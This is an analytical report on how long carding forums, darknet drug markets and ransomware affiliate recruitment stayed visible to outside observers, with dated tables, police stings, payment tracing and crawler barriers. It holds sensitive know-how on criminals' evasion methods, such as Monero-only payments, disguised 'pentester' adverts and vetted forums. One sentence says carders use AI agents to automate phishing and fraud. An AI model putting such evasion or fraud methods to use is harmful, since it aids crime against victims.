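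A language barrier does not make a forum dark in the sense used here, since an agency can hire people who speak the language. CarderPlanet was mostly in Russian from the start, yet investigators knew a lot about it. Distrust of newcomers and legal obstacles to arresting the people investigators identify are harder to overcome. Ukrainian police arrested Golubov in July 2005, but a court released him that December after two politicians vouched for his character.

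Sellers later moved much of the trade from forum threads to automated shops. SecurityWeek attributes the move mainly to profit, since a shop can take payments and deliver card numbers at any hour. But the shops also made buyers and sellers harder to follow. A buyer puts money into an account, picks some cards and leaves without posting, and can use a different nickname in every shop. A thief can upload stolen cards to somebody else's shop and collect a share of the sales. Neither the buyer nor the thief needs the public reputation that vendors had built on Shadowcrew.

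The shops still keep detailed records, but not in public. *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues) analysed a leaked database from one shop, covering January 2015 to January 2019. The shop listed more than 19 million stolen cards and earned close to $104 million. After removing inactive and duplicate accounts, the researchers counted 67,812 buyers and 121 sellers. The database also held about 260,000 Bitcoin addresses, 96% of which appeared on the public ledger.

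The shop had an ordinary web address, so outsiders could always see its stock. Security companies had copied its listings and banks had arranged test purchases, and Aliapoulios and colleagues used both to check that the leak was genuine. But outsiders could not tell which cards had sold, and 60% had not. Four years of sales became visible only because of a hacker, and a monitoring programme cannot rely on that happening.

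### Police kept finding ways in

The forums that followed Shadowcrew were small and wary of outsiders, but an FBI agent ended up running one of them, DarkMarket, which had more than 2,500 registered members at its peak. The agent, Keith Mularski, posed as a spammer called "Master Splyntr" and took advantage of a hacking war between the leaders of rival forums, according to Fordham University, where he later described the operation. Documents quoted in Wired's *Cybercrime Supersite 'DarkMarket' Was FBI Sting* show that the sting had begun by November 2006. Mularski closed the site on 4 October 2008.

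The FBI used those two years to compile files on members, with their internet addresses and activity on the site. In some cases it matched these files with transaction records from E-Gold, an electronic currency. The FBI (2008) reported 56 arrests. CardersMarket also had informants. Its founder, Max Butler, kept trusting one of them until 30 August 2007, according to InfoSec News, and agents arrested him six days later.

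Carder.su was active from 22 November 2005, according to the US Secret Service's *Operation Open Market* (2012). Mike Adams, a Secret Service agent, got in by taking over the online identity of "Celtic", a man arrested for cloning cards. Softpedia reports that Adams sold forged driving licences on the forum, first for three US states and eventually for 13. The forgeries were so good that the forum's administrator vouched for him even after a purge of members. At least 110 people bought from him. Investigators also used grand jury subpoenas to get into suspects' email accounts.

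In March 2012, 76 months after Carder.su began, agents arrested more than 19 people. Vetting had kept out strangers, but a police officer got in under a known criminal's name. Even an agent on the inside could not identify everyone. Softpedia reported that, of 27 suspects in the case, police had arrested six in the United States, 13 lived in countries where American police could not arrest them, and investigators knew the other eight only by their nicknames.

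A bank or a university could not have followed the trade this way, because it cannot sell forged licences to keep its place on a forum.

### Card trading in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can still find the trade fairly easily. *Carding ecosystem* (2025), by the research team at the security company Outpost24, names four especially active carding forums and 11 shops from the second half of 2025. Shop owners advertise on the forums, some under long-established names. The operator of one shop, Rescator, has been active since the early 2010s. But the public activity is mostly unsophisticated, and some markets require a payment before registration, partly to keep researchers out.

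Outpost24 also found fewer stolen cards on sale and less discussion. It attributes the decline to better fraud detection by banks and card companies, cheating among traders, and police action such as the seizure of the BidenCash market in June 2025. Some of the traders could have moved out of view, since some had been active on XSS, one of the large forums that Europol reports users leaving. But better fraud detection gives traders a good reason to quit altogether, so most of the decline is probably real. Experienced carders are experimenting with AI agents to automate phishing and fraud.

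### The dated entry: 41 months

The open period starts in May 2001, when CarderPlanet launched. Its main end date is October 2004, when the raids closed Shadowcrew and the trade began to move to smaller, more guarded sites.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Months from May 2001 | Confidence that outsiders lost most of their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarderPlanet's leaders close it and go underground | June to August 2004 | 37 to 39 | Low: Shadowcrew was still running |
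| Raids on Shadowcrew, then a move to more guarded sites | October 2004 | 41 (main figure) | Medium for sellers' identities, low for the trade as a whole |
| Sellers move to automated shops | By January 2015 | At most 164 | Medium for sellers' identities, low for stock and prices |
| None: forums and shops still visible | Second half of 2025 | At least 290 | Not applicable: a censored case |

The start date is probably too late. Vega founded an earlier carding site, Boa Factory, in the late 1990s, and Peretti describes forums where people were already selling card numbers then. The period should start with the first public post or sale on these earlier sites, but their dates are too vague to use. Even if Boa Factory opened as late as December 1999, the period up to October 2004 would be 58 months instead of 41.

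A stronger objection to the end date is that it relies mainly on accounts from Nagel and Orad. A closure alone does not count, so October 2004 qualifies only because of what people did next, and these accounts are the main evidence for that. Both described how things looked to people who tracked carders for a living, and neither estimated how much activity had moved out of sight. The change was also gradual, so the month of the raids marks its beginning better than its end.

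Police could still get into carding forums in 2012, and public forums and shops still show prices and new methods. The 41 months therefore apply best to observers trying to identify sellers from their public posts.

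## Darknet markets: short-lived sites in an ecosystem that stayed visible

After the Shadowcrew raids, card traders moved to smaller and more guarded sites. Drug sellers on the darknet have lost many more sites since 2011, but they have mostly moved to others that strangers can join. Operators depend on sales fees, so they need a steady supply of new customers. Researchers and police can usually join the same way those customers do. Outsiders can no longer see part of the payment trail, and some markets now limit how fast anyone can copy their pages, but outsiders can still read the listings.

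### Most markets close within a year

*Darknet markets ecosystem*, a timeline from the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA), the EU's drugs agency, gives the fullest count. It accompanies a joint report with Europol and covers more than 100 markets that sold drugs, up to July 2017. The markets lasted just over eight months on average. By that date, 78 had lasted less than a year, 13 between one and two years, nine between two and three, and three between three and four.

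These figures are somewhat too low, because 14 of the markets were still open. Seven of those 14 seem to be among the 78 only because they were young. One of them, Wall Street Market, lasted almost 32 months, from September 2016 to May 2019, according to the dates that ElBahrawy and colleagues list.

Later studies give much longer lifetimes. The six markets that Wang and colleagues crawled every week in 2021 and 2022 lasted 18, 19, 21, 26, 29 and 33 months. *Secure in the Dark?* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2025), a security study by the same team, covers 12 mainstream markets chosen in May 2023. Eight of them had closed by the end of August 2024, after 29 to 41 months in operation.

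Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose their markets. The six were between 9 and 27 months old when the weekly crawls began, so every one of them had already outlived the EMCDDA average. The eight were all at least two years old in May 2023, so the results could not include a shorter lifetime. This bias, which statisticians call late entry, arises when a study includes only cases that survived until observation began.

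| Source | Markets | Lifetime | Age when researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCDDA | 103, large and small, up to 2017 | Mean just over 8 months | Any |
| ElBahrawy and colleagues | 24 major markets that closed by 2019 | Median about 14 months | Any, but large enough to identify from payments |
| Wang and colleagues, weekly crawls | 6 that closed in 2021 or 2022 | 18 to 33 months | 9 to 27 months |
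| Wang and colleagues, security study | 8 that closed in 2023 or 2024 | 29 to 41 months | At least 24 months |

The 14-month median is calculated from ElBahrawy and colleagues' start and end dates, and some of the start dates are doubtful. For instance, they date the opening of the market Hansa to March 2014, but EMCDDA puts its lifetime at under two years, which would mean it opened after July 2015. Correcting that date would not change the median, because Hansa lasted longer than 14 months either way.

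Markets may also have started to last longer over time, but these samples differ too much to prove it. In 2017, the typical darknet market had been open for less than a year, while the few that had attracted most of the trade were often older.

Markets that survive their first year do not seem to become less likely to close. Ceci, Spagnoletti and Prencipe, in *Gatekeeping in Online Markets*, studied 56 markets that operated between October 2013 and March 2018. In their fullest model, the risk of closure rose by about 8% with each month of age. They left out another 25 markets for lack of data, and those could have behaved differently. Still, a rising risk is plausible. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large market attracts more police attention, and that its operators may have earned enough to want to leave.

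### Exit scams, retirements and raids

Operators close more markets than the police do. Wang and colleagues list 21 closures of major English-language markets, and classify ten as exit scams, in which the operators take their users' money, six as voluntary and five as the work of the police. They describe the list as starting in September 2019, but it includes Dream Market, which closed that April. For the 24 earlier closures, ElBahrawy and colleagues count 12 exit scams, nine raids and three voluntary closures. Exit scams make up about half of each list.

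An exit scam can be hard to recognise at first. Cartel Marketplace went offline on 21 December 2021, apparently because an attack flooded it with traffic, and users asked on the discussion site Dread when it would return. The operator last appeared on 24 December, and five days later Dread's administrator declared the closure an exit scam. Prices had fallen in the market's last weeks, and one seller accused the operators of secretly cutting them and changing the stock figures. This would have brought in more orders and put more money in escrow for the operators to steal.

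Other labels are uncertain too. White House Market counts as a voluntary closure because its operators announced their retirement, but many users complained that they never got their coins back, and Dread's administrators marked it as a dishonourable exit. When Monopoly Market disappeared in December 2021, the only evidence of a police seizure was a claim by the operator of a darknet information site. Police later confirmed their part in its closure when they announced Operation SpecTor.

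A market that stops accepting new sellers may be about to close. White House Market stopped accepting them five months before it closed, and Versus did so 17 days before. Wang and colleagues think the operators of such markets may already earn enough from existing customers and want to avoid further risk. Observers therefore have good reason to copy a site as soon as it stops accepting new sellers.

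It does not reliably predict a closure, however. Cartel was advertising for new sellers in October 2021, two months before it vanished. Monopoly and the Chinese-language market Tea Horse Road were both still growing when they closed. Wang and colleagues found no indicator that consistently predicted a closure.

Ceci and colleagues contradict themselves on whether invitation-only markets last longer. In their regression table, the risk of closure is about 2.7 times as high for invitation-only markets as for open ones, but in their discussion they write that invitation-only entry is associated with a lower risk. The table fits what happened at Versus. Even if the table is right, invitation-only entry may not have caused the closures, since operators may stop admitting strangers when they are already in trouble.

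### The next market is easy to find

Five other markets stayed open when Silk Road closed, and Silk Road 2.0 opened 35 days later. Police closed Silk Road 2.0 and at least eight other markets in November 2014, and Silk Road 3.0 appeared 35 days after that. Trade usually recovered sooner, within days, on markets that were already open.

ElBahrawy and colleagues could follow this movement because they had 133 million Bitcoin transactions, with the addresses already grouped by probable owner. They counted people as migrants if they began trading on another market only after their own had closed. Only 4% of migrants joined more than one market. The main destination after a closure took 66% of migrants on average, and its share of all trade roughly doubled to 27% within about six days. It was always one of the three surviving markets that already shared the most users with the closed one. After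 a raid, an observer could therefore have found most of the trade again by checking only a few sites.

The users who moved were also the most worth following, because the median migrant had traded about $3,900, ten times as much as the median user who did not reappear. Many of those who did not reappear were probably occasional buyers. But users who returned with a new Bitcoin wallet that the analysts could not link to the old one would also appear to have quit.

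In April 2022, police seized Hydra, a Russian-language market that had taken in more than $400 million since January. *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* reports that 12 new Russian-language markets took in about 24% more over five months than Hydra had earlier in the year. At least 70 darknet markets were open worldwide that November, and four of them had about 80% of the trade.

### What outsiders could learn from public pages

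Outsiders could also learn a lot about individual sellers. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) combined data from eight markets between 2011 and 2023, each with 372 to 6,101 sellers. They estimated sales from reviews, as Booij and colleagues did, and then tested whether a seller's early record predicted how much the seller would eventually earn.

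For each market, they divided the sellers into four equal groups by final revenue and trained a model to predict each seller's group. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right more than 40% of the time a fifth of the way through a market's life, and usually more than 60% of the time after two fifths. The best predictor of a seller's future wealth was making money quickly after joining. The model also worked on markets it had not been trained on, so investigators could use it to choose which sellers to watch on a new site, although it cannot reveal who they are.

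Some of the discussion about sellers did move off Reddit, where people reviewed sellers in public until the site banned it in 2018. One Reddit forum produced 1.85 million comments between October 2013 and September 2017. Cuevas and Christin found an even more useful source in the forum of Nemesis, a market they began crawling in November 2022. Everyone used the same name on that forum as on the market, whereas the researchers had been unable to match Reddit commenters reliably to market accounts.

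### Payments became harder to trace from 2019

ElBahrawy and colleagues, whose data end in July 2019, wrote that every darknet market accepted Bitcoin. White House Market, which opened in August 2019, and Archetyp, which opened in May 2020, accepted only Monero.

Monero hides the recipient, sender and amount of each payment, all of which Bitcoin's ledger shows. Each payment goes to a new one-time address, which conceals the recipient. The sender's signature proves that one member of a group made the payment, without showing which one. Analysts therefore can't group addresses by common ownership as they do with Bitcoin.

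Most markets still accepted Bitcoin, however. Of the 12 markets that Wang and colleagues studied in mid-2023, 11 accepted Bitcoin and ten accepted Monero. Only Archetyp accepted Monero alone. Investigators who made test purchases could therefore still have learned Bitcoin addresses on nearly all of these markets, although the most cautious sellers could avoid revealing one by taking only Monero.

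According to TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025*, 48% of the darknet markets that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis to investigators, calls this a sharp increase on earlier years, mainly among markets that serve Western customers.

However, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in 2025 that Eric Jardine, a researcher at the analysis company Chainalysis, saw Bitcoin regaining ground on darknet markets. Large exchanges had stopped trading Monero, which made it harder to buy and sell. Both claims can be true, because TRM Labs counts newly opened markets, many of them presumably small, while Jardine was describing transactions. The largest remaining markets that took Bitcoin closed after his interview, according to Europol, so Monero's share of Western trade may have grown again by the end of the year.

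Payments on Russian-language markets stayed visible for longer. These markets received more than 80% of all darknet market deposits in 2022, a share analysts could estimate only because they could trace the money. Neither of the two Chinese-language markets in the 2023 study accepted Monero. The shift to Monero therefore hid a large part of Western drug sales but probably a much smaller part of the worldwide trade.

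Even on Monero, some traces may remain. Academic researchers working with TRM Labs found that 14 to 15% of the reachable computers on Monero's network behaved unusually, and that a few operators seemed to control many of them. Someone who runs enough of these computers could see where some payments enter the network, which might help to locate a sender. Neither the researchers nor TRM Labs claim that this breaks Monero's encryption.

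Losing the payment trail also removes a way to check the other evidence. For markets that appear in both datasets, the table compares an estimate that adds up sales from public reviews, as Cuevas and Christin did, with one that adds up the bitcoin received at each market's known addresses.

| Market | Sales estimated from reviews | Bitcoin received by the market |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | $62 million | $141 million |
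| Silk Road 2.0 | $122 million | $70 million |
| Agora | $41 million | $148 million |
| Evolution | $44 million | $50 million |
| AlphaBay | $219 million | $529 million |
| Hansa | $13 million | $61 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than four for Hansa, and for Silk Road 2.0 the reviews give the larger figure. The estimates may differ because the periods do not match exactly, some buyers leave no review, people deposit money they never spend, and analysts miss some addresses. On a market that takes only Monero, an outsider can get only the estimate in the first column and cannot tell how far off it is.

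### Crawlers got slower, but they still work

Researchers collect listings with crawlers, programs that automatically open and save a site's pages. Visitors to many markets now have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. In *Counteracting Dark Web Text-Based CAPTCHA with Generative Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues call distorted-text puzzles the most common and most obstructive barrier to automated collection on the dark web.

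Some sites also limit how many pages one visitor can open. In 2021 Cartel allowed 300 requests in a session of 40 to 60 minutes. Wang and colleagues ran several accounts in parallel and still could not copy the whole market. By mid-2023 all 12 markets in their security study used CAPTCHAs and six put visitors in a queue. On one of these, Bohemia, the crawler could run unattended at about ten requests a minute. When it ran twice as fast, the site interrupted it within minutes.

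Operators use these measures for reasons that have little to do with researchers. Rivals attack markets by flooding them with traffic, and thieves build copies of the sites to steal passwords. A free software package called EndGame provides a queue, CAPTCHAs and request limits, and takes little technical skill to use. Wang and colleagues judged that modern software could easily solve every CAPTCHA they saw. Three of the 12 markets let people browse products without an account.

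Nobody seems to have kept a continuous record of the barriers to collection, but the number of snapshots (complete or partial copies) in the data that Cuevas and Christin used gives a rough idea of when collection became harder.

| Market | Period covered | Snapshots | Average days per snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | November 2011 to August 2013 | 133 | 5 |
| Pandora | November 2013 to October 2014 | 140 | 2 |
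| Silk Road 2.0 | November 2013 to October 2014 | 195 | 2 |
| Agora | December 2013 to February 2015 | 161 | 3 |
| Evolution | January 2014 to February 2015 | 43 | 9 |
| AlphaBay | December 2014 to May 2017 | 33 | 27 |
| Hansa | August 2015 to July 2017 | 14 | 50 |
| Nemesis | March 2022 to January 2023 | 10 | 33 |

Snapshots became much less frequent after 2014. Barriers to collection may explain part of this, but different teams collected the data, and AlphaBay was far larger than the earlier markets. The Nemesis figure makes collection look slower than it was, because the researchers took all ten snapshots in about 11 weeks and drew the data for earlier months from dated reviews still on the site.

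Old reviews make up for only some missed visits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Silk Road in which most items were on sale for less than three weeks. An observer who copied a market every 50 days would miss many such listings and what the sellers wrote in them.

Session limits make monitoring harder and force researchers to plan it for each site, but they can still realistically copy most sites every week. At the speed that Bohemia tolerated, a single crawler would need about 28 hours to open each of the just over 17,000 listings that Archetyp had in 2025. It would need about four and a half days for BlackOps, which had nearly 64,000 listings in November of that year. Cuevas and Christin crawled Nemesis at 32 pages a minute, more than three times the Bohemia speed.

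### Police ran Hansa for a month before closing it

Police who secretly take over a market can see much more than any crawler can. The Dutch police did this with Hansa, which they kept open for 30 days from 20 June 2017. AlphaBay closed during that period, on 4 or 5 July.

The timing took advantage of how users migrate. Most migration after a closure happens within about six days, and Hansa stayed open for about 15 days after AlphaBay disappeared. Activity rose abnormally on Hansa and on Dream Market, which the police did not control.

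While the police were running Hansa, it still looked like an ordinary market from outside. Cuevas and Christin's data on it run until 15 July 2017, 25 days after the police took control. Police takeovers also make closures harder to classify. Wang and colleagues note that when police run a market for a while and then shut it, the closure can look voluntary.

The effect on sellers is less clear. The main measurement, cited by Booij and colleagues, comes from Dream's forum, where roughly 40% of newly registered sellers had not kept an old identity. These sellers were either new to the trade or had returned under a different name. If many of them were returning, the operation made experienced sellers harder to follow from one market to the next. But the figure covers the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa together, so it does not isolate the effect of sellers learning that the police had been running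 Hansa.

Total trade kept growing until late 2018, so the operation did not scare most people away. In mid-2023, five of the 12 markets that Wang and colleagues examined guarded against a secret takeover by publishing a "warrant canary", a regular statement signed with the operator's PGP key. Each statement gives the date of the next one and includes something that could not have been known earlier, such as a code from the latest Bitcoin block. If a statement is late, users are supposed to assume that the operator has lost control, but operators often update their canaries a few days late. Police who seize the operator's private key can also sign the statements themselves.

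### Archetyp, Abacus and the markets of 2025

Archetyp was about 61 months old when police closed it in June 2025, which makes it one of the longest-lived darknet markets on record. Europol puts its total sales at €250 million or more. Police arrested its administrator, a 30-year-old German, in Barcelona, acted against a moderator and six of its biggest sellers, and seized assets worth €7.8 million.

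Abacus, once the largest market by number of listings, shut soon afterwards when it was nearly four years old, as did MGM Grand. Europol thinks their operators may have preferred to leave with the money before the police reached them too. It also reports that the average lifespan of markets fell further in 2025, though it gives no figure, and that new markets no longer have time to attract many users. Archetyp and Abacus are consistent with this because both opened years earlier.

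By the end of the year, BlackOps, TorZon and Nexus had the most listings. Europol also describes a move towards smaller markets that specialise in fraud tools, malware and access to hacked computers, and says some of these markets vet their members. The general drug markets stayed open to anyone, so the more technical part of the trade may be leaving public view first.

Observers could still see plenty on darknet markets that December. DarkOwl's *The State of Darknet Marketplaces in 2025* (2025), from a company that sells darknet data, draws on listings from a wide range of markets. Drugs made up 68% of the listings, fraud 13% and counterfeit goods 7%. About two thirds of the markets had public reviews, but only 16% of all listings had received any, and sellers may have written some of those themselves. DarkOwl could also map where sellers said they shipped from and to.

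### At least 179 months in view

The open period starts in January 2011, with the first public posts about Silk Road. The table gives separate dates for payments, automated collection and browsing because outsiders did not lose access to all three at the same time.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Months from January 2011 | How much outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Market opens with Monero only | August 2019 | 103 | Payments on that market, and later on others |
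| Session limits stop researchers copying all of Cartel | By December 2021 | At most 131 | Speed and completeness on some sites |
| Nearly half of new markets take only Monero | During 2025 | 168 to 179 | Payments on many new Western markets |
| None: listings, sellers' names and reviews still public | December 2025 | At least 179 (main figure) | Not applicable: a censored case |

The evidence is strong for the main figure, a minimum of nearly 15 years. Several independent teams copied the markets in different years, and a company was still doing so at the end of 2025. The evidence for the 103-month figure is much weaker. Some smaller market may have refused Bitcoin before White House Market did, and most markets still accepted it four years later. The 103-month figure marks when observers began to gradually lose the ability to trace payments, so it suits an observer who needs to trace them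 on every market, including payments to the most careful sellers.

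## Ransomware-as-a-service: open recruitment until May 2021, then private networks

Darknet markets stay open to strangers because they need buyers. Ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS) developers needed affiliates to break into victims' systems, and for about six years they advertised for them on forums that outsiders could read. In May 2021 the leading forums banned these adverts. Recruitment has been harder to follow since then, but some of it is still public, and the groups now publish the names of more victims than ever.

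### Why developers advertised

Writing ransomware takes different skills from getting it onto victims' computers. Developers who leave the break-ins to affiliates can reach more victims with less risk to themselves. McAfee's *Free Ransomware Available on Dark Web* describes an arrangement in which customers do most of the work.

The developers of GandCrab, a ransomware programme that appeared in January 2018, advertised for spammers and others who could already install software on large numbers of computers, according to the translation in LMNTRIX's *Behind the veil*. The developers supplied the software, updates, technical support and a payment page for victims, but needed affiliates to deliver the software. Affiliates kept 60% of each ransom, and large partners could keep up to 70%. The developers even posted an instructional video on YouTube.

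The developers advertised the programme publicly, but they accepted a limited number of people and could refuse anyone without giving a reason. Applicants had to explain in a private message where their victims would come from and how many they could reach each day. Herzog (2018), in *The GandCrab Ransomware Mindset*, also mentions security rules that affiliates had to accept. One rule in the advert forbade them to upload the software to virus scanners that pass samples to antivirus companies. Outsiders could read the terms and see the developers' nickname, but they could not see who joined.

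### Tox or GandCrab as the starting point

The earliest firmly dated public offer is a free kit called Tox. McAfee's *Meet 'Tox'* reports that the company's researchers found it on 19 May 2015 while searching dark web data. Anyone could register, enter a ransom amount and a "cause", solve a CAPTCHA and download working ransomware. The site took 20% of any ransom.

The developer of Tox left file paths in the code that included the word "Swogo", apparently the name of a user account on the developer's computer. The name may not identify anyone by itself, but early monitoring can record beginner's mistakes like this one. The opportunity was brief. According to Security Affairs' *Tox ransomware platform builder is now available for sale*, the owner was worried by the platform's popularity and soon put it up for sale.

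GandCrab, the other candidate, was a much bigger business than Tox. SANS Internet Storm Center's *GandCrab Ransomware* (2018) dates the first report of it to 26 January 2018. When the team announced its retirement on 31 May 2019, it had extorted more than $2 billion, according to Krebs on Security (2026). EU Most Wanted's *SHCHUKIN, DANIIL MAKSIMOVICH* (2026), a notice from the German authorities, attributes far less, several hundred million euros, to GandCrab and its successor, REvil, together.

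Tox fits the rule of counting from the first public post or sale. It is still a reasonable start even though its owner quickly gave up, because other developers made public offers before GandCrab, including a free kit that appeared in July 2017 and required no registration. The market may have started slightly earlier than Tox, because McAfee wrote only that easy ransomware kits had not yet appeared "in force". GandCrab is a better starting point for the narrower period in which organised groups recruited affiliates on the big forums.

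### The bans of May 2021

On 7 May 2021, the DarkSide group's ransomware infected Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape*, the FBI publicly linked the attack to DarkSide on 10 May, and the group posted a statement the same day saying it was apolitical and only wanted money. DarkSide had been recruiting affiliates for six months, and CrowdStrike thought an inexperienced affiliate had probably picked the target without enough research.

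DarkSide had advertised on XSS, one of the two main Russian-language forums for such ads. GandCrab, REvil, Netwalker and Avaddon had advertised there too, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads*. On 13 May, six days after the attack, the administrator of XSS banned the sale and rental of ransomware and all recruitment of affiliates. "There's too much publicity," he explained, as translated in Krebs on Security (2021). Exploit, the other main forum, announced a similar ban the next day, and RaidForums followed within hours, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*.

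RaidForums may never have really banned ransomware. The forum's administrator later called the announcement a joke, and members could keep trading ransomware there until the forum closed in April 2022, according to ReliaQuest, a security company that monitors the forums. New groups usually built a reputation on RaidForums before they moved to XSS and Exploit, so observers could still look for beginners' mistakes there for another 11 months.

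XSS and Exploit also deleted old adverts. Threads about Avaddon, DarkSide, LockBit and REvil disappeared from XSS. Anyone who began monitoring the forum the following week had to rely on other people's copies of the deleted threads. LMNTRIX had already published its translation of the GandCrab advert, and security companies sell access to archives of forum posts.

REvil and Avaddon announced that they would stop advertising on forums and would instead work with their existing affiliates and find new ones through recommendations. They could do this because they already had large networks. Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, appear to have shut down that weekend.

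One major group had never depended on public recruitment. CrowdStrike wrote that Wizard Spider, its name for the people behind the Trickbot malware and the Ryuk and Conti ransomware, already worked only with trusted partners. Part of the trade was therefore hidden even while other groups recruited openly on the forums.

### Adverts for "pentesters"

About a year later, ReliaQuest found that almost nobody complied with the ransomware bans on XSS and Exploit. Groups avoided the word "ransomware" and wrote that their team was looking for "pentesters", people whom companies pay to test their security by breaking in. A representative of the group AvosLocker called himself "Avos", used the group's logo as his profile picture and had deposited a few thousand dollars with the forum.

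Observers could sometimes recognise affiliates too, because some members advertising for access to large companies had received positive reputation points from ransomware operators. But groups could no longer describe their software or the terms they offered, so observers lost those details.

Groups also tried other channels. Flashpoint's *After Ransomware Ads Are Banned On Cybercrime Forums* describes an AvosLocker advert of 22 July 2021 that a bulk-messaging service sent to users of Jabber, a chat system. Adverts sent to so many strangers can easily reach a researcher. Other groups recruited on Telegram, on their own sites or on a new forum called RAMP.

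### RAMP, a forum where ransomware was allowed

RAMP opened on 12 July 2021, two months after the bans. CloudSEK's *The Rise and Fall of RAMP* says its founder, Mikhail Matveev, reused the servers and web address of his earlier ransomware operation, Babuk. From 13 August, applicants had to either have a good reputation and at least two months' history on XSS or Exploit, or pay $500. Rapid7's *Selling Ransomware Breaches* (2024) adds that applicants who didn't pay also needed at least ten posts.

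These rules kept out casual visitors, but a security company could easily afford $500. Matveev's successor, who called himself Stallman, waived the fee in spring 2023 to attract users from BreachForums, whose operator the FBI had just arrested. Groups on RAMP could describe their software and terms openly, so an observer could learn more about a ransomware programme there than from the disguised adverts on XSS. New groups gained the most from this openness, since they had no reputation to attract affiliates.

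A leaked copy of the forum's database, covering November 2021 to January 2024, shows how much of the business was public. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* counted 14 RaaS programmes that advertised there. The share they offered affiliates rose from 80% of each ransom in February 2022 to 90% in May 2023. The forum also had 333 threads offering access to companies' networks. The most active seller, "inthematrix", posted 41 of these and had 41 private conversations with buyers. When he publicly offered access to a South Korean company with a reported $16 billion in revenue, buyers wrote to him within hours to negotiate in private messages that outsiders could not see.

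RAMP was also quieter at times than its reputation suggests. Members started 345 threads in the last quarter of 2021, 67 in the last quarter of 2022 and 300 in the last quarter of 2023. Comparitech attributes the low point to police pressure. ReliaQuest attributes it to users' suspicion that the forum's second owner had links with the police. This fits the timing better, because activity was already falling in early 2022, when the suspicion began. Conti, one of RAMP's biggest advertisers, closed in May 2022.

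### The seizure in January 2026 and the forums that followed

The FBI seized RAMP on 28 January 2026, and screenshots of what looked like its database soon appeared on Telegram. Stallman said the screenshots were fake and the disks had been encrypted. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) reports that several former members recognised parts of the material as genuine, and CloudSEK says trusted intermediaries compared private messages and found they matched. Rapid7 considers it plausible that someone copied the database before the seizure. Comparitech's copy supports this, since it ends two years before the seizure.

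The database holds 340,333 records of internet addresses for 4,788 users, connection data that outsiders normally cannot get. Most of the addresses lead only to the Tor network, but some belong to home internet connections. Of the 7,707 registered accounts, 94 used Gmail addresses, several of which seem to contain real names. According to ZeroFox, another security company, the screenshots also showed an email address that the operator of LockBit had allegedly used to register.

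Ransomware groups then moved to both closed and open forums. T1erOne, which opened in February, admits people who prove they have been active on other criminal forums or pay $450. Qilin, the most active ransomware group of 2026, soon advertised there. Rehub, running since August 2025, requires only a username, a password and the answer to a simple security question. LockBit and a newer group called The Gentlemen had been on Rehub since September 2025, and DragonForce joined on the day the FBI seized RAMP.

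Public recruitment has continued since March 2026. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* describes a partnership between The Gentlemen and BreachForums, where hackers also sell access to companies' networks. In May, The Gentlemen's administrator was still posting promotional graphics on the forum.

Sales of access have become less visible. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* that ZeroFox found public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026. These listings can be an early sign of a ransomware attack. ZeroFox thinks it very likely that the sellers moved to private channels, most often an encrypted messenger called Tox (unrelated to the 2015 kit of the same name). Ransomware groups claimed more victims over the same period, so the supply of access probably did not fall.

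The remaining public listings may also mislead observers, because they will increasingly show the cheap end of the market. Basic access, which averaged about $1,427 in early 2023, cost less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Access to the accounts that control a company's whole Windows network averaged about $8,000, and ZeroFox expects such sales to stay within private relationships.

### The dated entry: 72 months, or 40 from GandCrab

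The main end date is 13 May 2021, when XSS banned ransomware adverts. The table counts calendar months from both possible starting points.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Months from Tox (May 2015) | Months from GandCrab (January 2018) | What outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS bans ransomware adverts | 13 May 2021 | 72 (main figure) | 40 | Plain recruitment adverts and old threads on the main forums |
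| RAMP starts to vet applicants | 13 August 2021 | 75 | 43 | Free entry to the main forum that still allowed detailed adverts |
| Public access listings down by about 40% | Early 2026 | 128 to 130 | 96 to 98 | Many early warnings of attacks |
| None: some groups still recruit in public | May 2026 | At least 132 | At least 100 | Not applicable: a censored case |

The exact date of the ban is known, but its effect is much less certain. ReliaQuest's findings are strong evidence that outsiders did not lose most of their view of the trade in May 2021. The 72-month period therefore applies to an observer who wanted to read groups' own descriptions of their programmes on the forums where they had always posted them. For an observer who only needed to know which groups were recruiting, the period had still not ended in 2026.

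### Victims and payments stayed visible

Outsiders can count some ransomware victims, because many groups name victims on leak sites to pressure them. ZeroFox recorded about 573 claimed victims a month in 2025 and about 718 a month from January to October 2026. It recorded at least 2,381 in the third quarter of 2026, its highest quarterly total.

These counts include false claims and leave out some real victims. ZeroFox expects exaggerated claims to become routine in 2027. A victim who pays quickly may never appear on a leak site, and payment used to be common. Among clients of Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, 76% paid in 2019 and 41% in 2022. A leak site also shows the group's name but usually not that of the affiliate who carried out the attack.

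Ransom payments have also left a trail. The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by $300 million in 2022* reports that the analysis company Chainalysis first found $602 million in ransoms for 2021, then raised the figure to $765.6 million as it identified more addresses. The extra payments were already on public ledgers before Chainalysis identified them. In 2022, 48.3% of ransom money went to mainstream exchanges, where police may be able to freeze it, although most of that share went to a few offshore companies.

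### Short-lived names, long-lived criminals

Chainalysis also found that the average ransomware strain, meaning a particular version of the software, stayed active for 265 days in 2020, 153 in 2021 and 70 in 2022. Criminals were switching between strains, and analysts could often follow them as they did, so the decline doesn't show that observers had less and less time to study each group.

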